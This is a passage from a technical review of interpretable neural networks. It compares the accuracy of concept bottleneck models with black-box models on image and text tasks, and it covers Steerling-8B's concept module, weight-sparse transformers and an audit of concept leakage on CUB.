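Stammer, Rao and colleagues introduced AnyBottle in *ANYBOTTLE*, published in October 2026. The method starts from the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the backbone, rather than from a list of phrases. It also uses an opaque teacher, a small two-layer network trained on the same backbone. In each round it finds the images where the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the regions of those images that affect the teacher's output but not the bottleneck's. It then adds the feature that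 best accounts for the difference. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, one round added a feature for small spheres, which improved the recognition of golf balls. Selection stops when the bottleneck's accuracy is close to the teacher's or no longer improves, and an automated agent names the features only afterwards.

Gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the bottleneck did better. CBM-Suite is the distilled bottleneck of Tapli and colleagues. For AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues tabulate only the gap, averaged so that every class counts equally.

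| Model | Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Bottleneck | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-Suite | ImageNet100 (objects) | ResNet-50 | 4,751 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
| CBM-Suite | ImageNet100 (objects) | Perception Encoder | 4,751 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| CBM-Suite | Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 | – | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |
| Concept Flow | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 3.0 |
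| Concept Flow | CIFAR-100 (objects) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 200 | 72.3% | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| Concept Flow | TinyImageNet (objects) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 | 70.8% | 75.3% | 4.5 |
| Concept Flow | CUB (birds) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 | 65.7% | 71.7% | 6.0 |
| Concept Flow | UCF101 (human actions) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 202 | 84.6% | 95.0% | 10.4 |
| AnyBottle | Imagenette (objects) | CLIP-DINOiser | 34 | – | – | −0.3 |
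| AnyBottle | Dogs-10 (breeds) | CLIP-DINOiser | 37 | – | – | 1.8 |
| AnyBottle | Machines-15 (vehicles) | CLIP-DINOiser | 110 | – | – | −0.3 |
| AnyBottle | Mixed-20 (animals, machines) | CLIP-DINOiser | 76 | – | – | 0.3 |
| AnyBottle | Flowers-102 (flowers) | CLIP-DINOiser | 166 | – | – | −1.1 |
| AnyBottle | ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | CLIP-DINOiser | 447 | – | – | 2.2 |

Stammer and colleagues write that AnyBottle matches or exceeds its teacher across these datasets. This is generous, since AnyBottle was about two points behind on dog breeds and skin lesions. Its leads on Imagenette and Machines-15 are no larger than the variation between training runs, so flowers is the only clear win. Still, a gap of two points or less on five of the six datasets is a strong result for a constrained model that uses at most 166 concepts.

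### How strong the black boxes are

Each black box in the table uses the same backbone as the bottleneck model it is compared with. This is the right way to measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy, because little else differs between the two models. Someone deciding which model to deploy, however, needs to know how the bottleneck model compares with the best black box available.

The results on birds show how much these two comparisons can differ. In the 2026 comparison, Wang and Paschke's black box identifies only 71.7% of the birds in CUB because it is a single layer on top of general-purpose CLIP features. The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained in 2020 identified 82.5%, and even their bottleneck model identified 80.1%. Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck model reaches 86.7% with a backbone trained on birds, so a constrained model can also beat a poorly chosen black box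 by a wide margin.

Better backbones help both black boxes and bottleneck models, and in Tapli and colleagues' experiments they helped the bottleneck more. Replacing ResNet-50 with the newer Perception Encoder raised the black box's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 91.3% to 96.6%. The distilled bottleneck rose from 85.5% to 96.1% with the same replacement and concept scores from a different vision-language model, SigLIP. Part of that gain came from SigLIP, since the bottleneck reached 90.1% with SigLIP and ResNet-50. The original gap of 5.8 points was therefore due largely to the components and only partly to the bottleneck constraint.

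AnyBottle's teachers are modest too. They are two-layer networks on frozen features, and Stammer and colleagues describe the one for skin lesions as weak. Three of the six datasets each consist of 10 to 20 classes they picked from ImageNet. Matching such a teacher shows that a short list of features can carry nearly all the information the teacher uses, but not that a bottleneck would match a large network trained end to end on a harder task.

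### Side channels

A bottleneck could also match a black box's accuracy because information bypasses the concepts. Some designs openly add unnamed units next to the named concepts, which recovers accuracy. If named concepts contribute 2.0 to a species' score of 5.5 and unnamed units contribute 3.5, the concepts account for only 36% of the score. Koh and colleagues note that a person also can't test the effect of correcting a single concept if the model has a second route from the image to the label. Tapli and colleagues reject such side channels for this reason and use distillation instead.

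The route around the concepts may also be hidden. In many recent bottlenecks, the concept scores are weighted sums of the backbone's features, and the label scores are weighted sums of the concept scores. Call the features z and the two tables of weights W₁ and W₂. Then

label scores = W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z,

which is just another weighted sum of the features. With enough concepts, it can equal any linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. It is like being told that x + y = 7 and x − y = 3. Anyone can work out that x is 5 and y is 2, even if someone has named the two sums "wing colour" and "beak shape".

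To show that a linear bottleneck can bypass its concepts, Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with terms from Roman law. The bottleneck still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. They then tried to prevent the bypass by adding a non-linear step between the features and the concept scores, so that the two tables of weights no longer merge into one. With sensible concepts and no distillation, the linear bottleneck scored 88.0%, which was 3.3 points below the black-box model, and the non-linear one scored 82.3%, which was 9.0 points below. A small gap for a linear bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that interpretable models lose little accuracy.

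The non-linear step didn't fully prevent the model from scoring well with meaningless concepts. With random strings, the model lost roughly 25 points but still scored about 60% on a task where guessing gets 1%. Wang and Paschke found something similar with random phrases from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary bottleneck scored 89.2% with 60 random phrases, compared with 90.9% with LaBo's meaningful concepts. Their tree fell further, from 91.6% to 76.5%, but on TinyImageNet it still scored 64.9% with random phrases, compared with 70.8% with meaningful ones. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts in the way their names suggest.

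This test doesn't apply to AnyBottle, because AnyBottle selects its features before anyone names them. Concept leakage through the exact strength of its features is still possible, but Stammer and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature is either present or absent. That version stayed within about 1.2 points of the teacher on the five collections of ordinary photographs and did slightly better than the teacher on dog breeds, so AnyBottle's near-parity on ordinary photographs doesn't depend on finely graded scores. However, the present-or-absent version needed more features on every dataset (90 instead of 34 on Imagenette), and on skin lesions the gap grew to 4.6 points.

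Leaks are also harder to sustain when a model may use only a few concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) measured how this limit affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a linear bottleneck scored 62.1% with an average of ten concepts per class but only 27.5% with three. Their own model gives each concept a curve instead of a single weight, so a concept can have no effect below some threshold and a large effect above it. It scored 66.9% with ten concepts and 55.4% with three. On birds, the curves brought no consistent advantage, and the linear model was slightly ahead with ten concepts. These results show that a bottleneck's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many concepts a reader has to go through. They don't measure the gap between black-box and interpretable models, because the comparison has no black-box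 figure.

### Scenes, actions and other tasks

The accuracy gaps in the table depend on the task as well as the model. For everyday objects, they range from zero to about six points, and are below one point on some collections with the strongest backbones and with AnyBottle's selected features. For closely related breeds and species, they range from zero on flowers to six points on birds. The largest gaps are 11.9 points for scenes and 10.4 points for human actions.

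Wang and Paschke's results allow a fairly clean comparison between objects and actions. CIFAR-100 and UCF101 have about the same number of classes, and Wang and Paschke's models used the same backbone and about 200 concepts for each. Yet the gap to the black box was 5.2 points for objects (CIFAR-100) and 10.4 for actions (UCF101). The loss came from forcing the information through the concepts, not from the tree. When they kept the tree but let it use the raw features, it scored 93.7% on actions, less than one point below the black box.

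One likely reason is that an action or a scene depends on how things are arranged. "Ball", "arm" and "grass" may all be present whether someone is throwing or catching. Tapli and colleagues make the related point that bottlenecks that find their concepts in separate regions of a picture tend to miss context and relations. Better components might close the gap on scenes. With a Perception Encoder, Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck reached 54.6% on Places365, compared with 47.3% for the ResNet-50 black box, but they report no black-box result with that encoder on this dataset.

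In object detection, a model must draw a box around each object and name it. Bénard and colleagues tried this on xView, a collection of overhead images in which some cars are only a few pixels wide. An ordinary black-box detector draws the boxes, and their bottleneck then labels each one as a vehicle, an aircraft or a vessel, using concepts for the object and its surroundings, such as a road or the sea. With ten concepts per class, the bottleneck's labels had a balanced accuracy of 93%, measured against the detector's own labels.

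That figure measures agreement with the detector, so a bottleneck that copied all the detector's labels, including its mistakes, would score 100%. If the detector's labels remain in use, the bottleneck is a post-hoc explanation of them. If the bottleneck's labels replace them, the naming of objects is constrained but the search for them is still opaque, as Bénard and colleagues acknowledge. An aircraft that the detector misses never reaches the bottleneck, so no concept explains the miss.

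None of these studies builds a constrained model that locates objects or performs segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or region. Segmentation has a fixed list of labels, so a designer could in principle compute concepts for each small patch of the image. Open-ended description is harder to fit into a bottleneck because a description may mention any object, its position, what it is doing and how it relates to everything else. The designer would need either an enormous list of concepts or a way of combining them. None of the studies compares a constrained model with black-box models that describe pictures in ordinary sentences, so the accuracy gap for that task is unmeasured.

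## Accuracy comparisons on text

The accuracy gap on text depends on whether a model classifies text or writes it. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, like an image classifier, while a model that writes chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The most ambitious constrained model that writes text, Steerling-8B, dates only from 2026.

### Classifying and writing

AG News is a standard test collection of news stories labelled as world, sport, business or technology. A few dozen concepts, such as "mentions a share price" or "reports a match result", can capture most of the differences between these topics, and a language model can list them. Small constrained models can compete with black-box models on tasks like this because people can name nearly all the useful features. Noisy labels, such as readers' verdicts on ironic film reviews, should narrow the accuracy gap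 further.

Writing is much harder to constrain. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, so a 500-token reply takes 500 choices among 100,281 options. The right choice may depend on grammar, tone, a fact about chemistry or a name from ten pages earlier, and no short list of concepts covers all of that.

Several next words are usually acceptable, so researchers measure a model that generates text by its loss instead of its accuracy. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss), and a probability of 10% gives 2.30 nats.

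### Earlier designs

A rationale selector classifies text with two networks. The first picks a few words, called the rationale, and the second receives only those words and predicts the label. The loss in accuracy depends on how many words the first network can pass on. If it passes on the whole text, no accuracy is lost, but the rationale explains nothing. If it can pass on only three words of "The plot is thin, but I have rarely laughed so much", it might choose "plot is thin", and the second network might then label the review negative. Both networks are still black boxes, and the first can again encode the answer in its choice of words.

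*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that can also generate text. One is the Backpack language model, which stores a set of fixed "sense" vectors for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it adds up the senses of the words so far, giving each a weight of zero or more. The senses don't change with context, so a person can inspect which words each one makes more likely. But the weights depend on context, and an opaque network computes them. Adding up senses probably makes it harder to represent an expression such as "hot dog", whose meaning is not the sum of its parts.

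Incomplete concept lists are an especially severe problem for concept-bottleneck language models. CB-LLM, one such model, therefore has an unnamed path alongside the named concepts, trained to carry no information about them. Gao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of expressive power or the extra labelling that results from forcing a model's internal variables to match human concepts. Another design, Codebook Features, learns a dictionary of internal features without labels, but its developers tested it only on fairly small language models and a few tasks.

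### Where Steerling-8B's concepts come from

Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general writing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they made one. (Andreas Madsen also led the 2024 paper that proposed training networks so that their explanations can be tested.)

The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model attached 10 to 15 tags to each passage, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model then named each remaining cluster, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts. Most are subjects, about 80 are tones, and the rest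 belong to a few other categories.

A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to any passage and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. The labels are somewhat imprecise. Another language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present.

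### How the concept module splits a score

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Because it was trained on text with blanks, a researcher can blank out an input word without producing an out-of-distribution input, as Guide Labs' definition of faithfulness requires.

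The main network is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which alternates attention with small networks that process each position separately. For each position, it produces a list of numbers, h. In an ordinary model, the output layer turns h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept module, which rewrites it as a sum:

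h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

Each concept has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The named part is the sum of the 33,732 directions, each multiplied by its strength. About 101,000 unnamed concepts work the same way, but the model learns them during training and nobody labels them. The residual is the rest of h. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

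The output layer only takes weighted sums, so the score of any token splits in the same way:

score = share from named concepts + share from unnamed concepts + share from the residual.

As an invented example, suppose the token "goal" has a score of 3.0. The named concepts "association football" and "sports journalism" might contribute 0.9 and 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Unnamed concepts contribute 1.2 and the residual 0.4. These contributions add up exactly to the score, whereas a post-hoc attribution often only estimates them.

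However, the split is exact whatever the concepts are, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If every concept had a strength of zero, the residual would contribute all 3.0 and the sum would still be correct. The module also removes no information when the model runs, since the three parts add up to h again, so the name "bottleneck" doesn't fit well. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

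They rely on training to make the model use the named concepts. One penalty applies when a concept's strength disagrees with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages rather than single tokens, so the model computes the chance that the concept appears at least once. If three tokens have strengths of 0.5 each, that chance is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Other penalties push the unnamed concepts to cover what the labelled ones miss, without repeating them. Training also randomly drops some of the residual so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily. Early in training, the correct labels often replace the model's own concept strengths, which makes it harder for those strengths to pick up extra information.

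The layers below the module remain opaque. A reader can see that "association football" added 0.9 to the score of "goal", but not how the network decided that the text was about football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

### What the concept contribution metric counts

To measure how much of each score goes through concepts, Guide Labs uses a metric called concept contribution:

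concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where the bars mean that negative shares count as positive. For the token "goal", this is (1.4 + 1.2) / 3.0, or 87%. Yet the named concepts account for only 1.4 / 3.0, or 47%. The other 40 points come from concepts that have no name, and a reader learns little from being told that unnamed concept 61,204 favoured "goal".

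The metric can also mislead because it ignores the signs of the contributions. If named concepts added 2.0 to the score, unnamed ones subtracted 2.0 and the residual added 0.4, the metric would be 91%, even though the residual alone would give the same score.

Steerling-8B's measured concept contribution is 87.6%, so the residual is fairly small by comparison. But named concepts could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of that contribution. Tapli and colleagues rejected unnamed side channels in image models because of this uncertainty, and Steerling-8B has two such channels.

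### Whether people understand the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. For each concept, the researchers listed words that are unusually common in the passages labelled with it. They ranked the words by

lift = frequency in the concept's passages / frequency in all passages.

If "penalty" makes up 0.2% of the words in football passages and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20.

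Nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts without seeing the names. They wrote their own names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same list, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
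|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library, named by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

The participants clearly preferred the library's names to the wrong ones, and slightly preferred them to names other people had written. But the second round covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and the first round suggests that a sizeable minority of concepts have no clear meaning.

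The study also didn't test whether Steerling-8B's explanations are right. The word lists came from the training text, so the results show that the names fit the passages, but not that the variable called "association football" inside the trained model represents only football. Guide Labs offers a weaker test of that, in which a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept makes most likely. The average match was 3.77 out of 5.

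Another sign comes from steering, or adding a concept's direction to the network's internal numbers to make the text express that concept. Steering worked poorly after the main training run, and some of the less common concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered toward them. A short extra phase of training on steering improved the results. In a separate trial, such a phase barely changed benchmark scores.

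### Whether the penalty grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept module adds a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow as models get larger. To test this, they trained small models with and without the module, both ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models. At each of four computing budgets, they tried four to six model sizes and gave the larger models fewer tokens, so that the total computation stayed about the same. The budgets covered roughly a thousandfold range. They then took the lowest loss at each budget and fitted the curve

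lowest loss = a × C^α,

where C is the amount of computation. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. A second fit, to all the models, estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited size and data.

| Model | α | Estimated floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
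| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

As computation increased, the models with the concept module improved faster than those without it, which suggests that the module does not impose a growing penalty. For left-to-right models, a thousand times more computation multiplies the loss by 0.62 with the module and by 0.66 without it.

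This is good evidence that any penalty did not grow over the range tested, but much weaker evidence about larger models. The module has a fixed list of concepts, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters (the adjustable numbers) in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. It therefore handicaps the smallest constrained models most, and Madsen and colleagues say this probably makes the curves too steep. The fits can't show whether the two curves would run side by side, cross or move apart at larger sizes.

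The estimated floors are even less informative. Taken literally, they imply that a model with concepts would eventually predict text better than one without, though the module seems unlikely to have this benefit. The intervals are also very wide. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from almost perfect prediction to a loss not far below Steerling-8B's.

Guide Labs also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. It predicted 2.61 nats and measured 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than expected. That is a reasonable forecast for a model so much larger, but it checks only the curve for models with concepts. Measuring the gap at this size would require a second eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module, which the scaling comparison does not include.

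In one of the company's trials, researchers removed the residual from a smaller model, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. The model lost so much capability that they put the residual back. The module may reduce capability only slightly largely because the residual lets so much information bypass the concepts. These results don't show that a language model could put everything through named concepts with only a small, fixed loss of capability.

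Guide Labs also claims that models become easier to understand as they grow. Its four interpretability metrics improved with more computation across the small models. In the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, however, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply, and the company had to change the training to reduce it. All of these figures are Guide Labs' measurements of its own models.

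### Steerling-8B against other open models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of seven or eight billion parameters. It says that each of the six used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B, but also that Steerling-8B outperforms models trained on comparable budgets. The Steerling-8B base model beats only LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek. The first column of figures gives the average over seven benchmarks for the base models, which only continue text. The second gives the average over six benchmarks after training to follow instructions.

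| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base model, Steerling-8B, scores within about 10% of its peers' average. The six peers average 57.8%, and Steerling-8B trails that average by 6.2 points, or about 11%. It trails the best of them, OLMo 2, by nearly 16 points. After instruction training, the gap to the average widens to about 12 points, or 26%.

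It is unclear how much of this is due to the concept module, because training data clearly has a large effect too. After its main run, Steerling-8B solved 14% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, raised this to 44%, compared with 13% for LLaMA 2, which had a similar computing budget. Guide Labs also blanked out too many words for much of the main run, a mistake unrelated to concepts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak before the later training restored them.

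These scores therefore don't isolate the module's effect on accuracy. They do show that a language model with named concepts can write, answer questions and outperform some well-known opaque models of similar size and computing budget. The most similar opaque model is LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. LLaDA scores about 10 points higher, but it was trained on different data and, according to Guide Labs, with more computation.

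### Transformers with very few connections

Steerling-8B makes only the last step of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable, in much smaller models. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. A weight is the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others, and a single concept may be spread over many units. Allowing only a few connections per unit favors keeping each concept in one place.

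After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

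For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They removed as many units as possible, fixing each at its average activity, while holding the loss on the task at a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to about 86% probability for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

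The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention step later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and the researchers used it to predict an error. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the signal should become too weak in a very long list. The full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This strongly supports the explanation, because the researchers had not used these failures to build it.

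### How many single connections make sense

Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks might not be typical of the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked nonzero weights at random from parts of the network and tested whether a short rule could describe when each one matters. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking".

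To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it at those places leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the places outside it accounted for no more than 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

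The strictest version of the test also required the rule to work reliably on ten samples of new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, and in another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% did. In two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% passed. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model still have no short description that passes.

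### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compare sparse and dense models at the same loss, so their comparison measures the difference in computation instead of accuracy. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current methods use sparse weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

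Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones with the same number of nonzero weights. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, the researchers have had trouble keeping the models interpretable. Interpreting them is also slow. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took one person about a day to interpret by hand. They add that complex behaviour might involve enormous circuits or have no simple description.

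### Distance from the strongest models

Neither approach has produced anything close to the strongest language models of 2026. Steerling-8B's base model solves 44% of GSM8K and 8% of a harder mathematics benchmark, while leading models now solve nearly all of both. Most of the open models in Guide Labs' comparison date from 2023 and 2024 and are also far behind the leaders. The weight-sparse models write only simple Python.

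Madsen and colleagues estimate that the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, so its size would probably not stop anyone from adding named concepts to a much larger model. But no laboratory has published such a model. Besides being larger, the strongest models go through long training that rewards them for solving problems, while Steerling-8B learned only from example answers. Training that rewards only results might teach a model to use its named concepts for other purposes, or to rely on the unnamed ones instead.

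Long answers are a further difficulty, which nobody has addressed at that scale. Steerling-8B's split applies to one token at a time, so a 2,000-token solution comes with 2,000 splits of up to 160 concepts each. Guide Labs adds these up over short passages, which helps show what a passage is about. It's less clear that adding them up would show why a model solved a problem one way rather than another, or whether its written reasoning led to its answer.

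Gao and colleagues rule out training a frontier model as a weight-sparse transformer and suggest aiming for the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also propose training a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one and translating between the two at every layer. In a first trial with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, making it much more likely to close the text with a single mark. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model, and its faithfulness has to be tested like that of any other post-hoc explanation.

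## Audits of the interpretable models' own explanations

A concept bottleneck model explains an output by listing its concept scores and their weights. For one photograph, it might show that "red wing" had a score of 0.9 and added 1.8 to the total for a species. This describes the model's final calculation exactly, because the final layer only multiplies scores by weights and adds them up. But "red wing" is just the designers' name for a variable that may respond to the shape of the bird's head or the branch it sits on. If it does, the explanation misidentifies what the model detected in the photograph.

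### Concept leakage

Suppose that two equally common species both have red wings and that no other concept on the list separates them. The network gives photographs of species A a "red wing" score of 0.9 and photographs of species B a score of 0.7, because the score also depends on the shape of the beak. The final layer can exploit this. If it computes

total for A − total for B = 20 × (red wing score − 0.8),

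the result is +2 for every photograph of A and −2 for every photograph of B, so the model always tells them apart. Its explanation shows only that both birds have red wings. If someone rounds the scores to yes or no, both become 1, the result is +4 for every photograph, and the model calls every bird A. It is then right half the time, no better than guessing.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the true concepts. In this example, that is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. On real photographs, researchers have to estimate that best accuracy.

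Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage through mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept score leaks information about the task if

I(concept score; label) > I(true concept; label).

Knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help distinguish the two red-winged species, but the "red wing" score provides one bit of information, enough to tell them apart if they are equally likely. A score can also leak information about another concept. For example, the "red wing" score can reveal the shape of the beak.

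Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concluded that graded concept scores encode unwanted extra information, which can make the final layer harder to interpret. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps that same year to show that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that define it.

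### The audit of bird classifiers

The most detailed test so far is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026). To measure how well the concepts alone could identify a bird, the researchers first trained classifiers on only the 112 yes/no attributes that people had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier picked the right species out of 200 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models usually exceed 70% on this dataset.

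The other 30 or so points may still be legitimate. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph, so the attributes contain errors, and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes/no answer leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a reference point rather than a ceiling.

Most bottlenecks learn from Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which give every bird of a species the same attributes. These labels agree with the answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time because, for example, a bird's legs may be out of view or the sexes of a species may look different. A model that reported only what each picture shows should therefore match the majority-vote labels about 82% of the time, but the bottlenecks in the audit matched them about 95%. To do that, a network has to use cues to the species to fill in attributes that the picture doesn't show.

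The researchers then checked whether the concept scores account for each model's output. They froze the trained model and fitted a new linear classifier to its concept scores, first as they were and then rounded to yes or no. They also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. Its final layer uses these lists, but the reader sees only one score per concept.

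| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Using only its concept scores | Using only rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Same for the whole species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Same for the whole species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | Separate for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Separate for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

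Between 7 and 15 points of the concept embedding model's accuracy come from information that its visible scores don't contain. For the ordinary bottleneck, the figure is only 1 to 4 points, and part of that may instead come from training the new classifier separately.

Rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point when all birds of a species share their labels, but the scores may still leak information. With shared labels, the list of 112 yes/no answers can itself identify the species. A network can recognise a sparrow by its head and then output the standard answers for that species, including those for the wings and tail. Rounding doesn't prevent this because it only removes small differences between scores, such as 0.9 versus 0.7.

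To find out where the extra information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score could use. In an ordinary deep network, a score for beak colour can depend on most or all of the image. They replaced the backbone with BagNet, a network that computes each feature from a small square patch, and again fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores.

| Region available to each feature | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on species |
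|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry roughly as much information about the species as the human answers do. Some of the lost accuracy was probably legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing, and changing the backbone alters more than patch size. When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel version to predict the species, species accuracy rose to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 71% because the species training had pushed the scores away from what their names describe.

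Small patches also let the researchers see which part of the picture produced a score. With shared labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. The network was mostly using the head, which identifies the species well, to predict body, wing and tail concepts. Training on separate labels for each photograph narrowed the gap to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, though scores for tail and leg concepts still peaked in the right place less than 10% of the time.

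In a last test, they blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a person reading the scores would have found no reason for the change. The 33-pixel model did better, since blurring the right part lowered its scores far more than blurring a random area.

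The audit covers only CUB, which has unusually poor labels, and Saralajew and colleagues did not test whether human corrections work. The audit is still damaging because CUB is the standard benchmark for these models and provides much of the evidence that they nearly match black boxes.

### Concepts learned from other images or other models

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which include the label-free models, add a layer of concept scores to a trained network and leave the rest frozen. That layer learns the concepts from a separate set of labelled images or from labels that a vision-language model produces.

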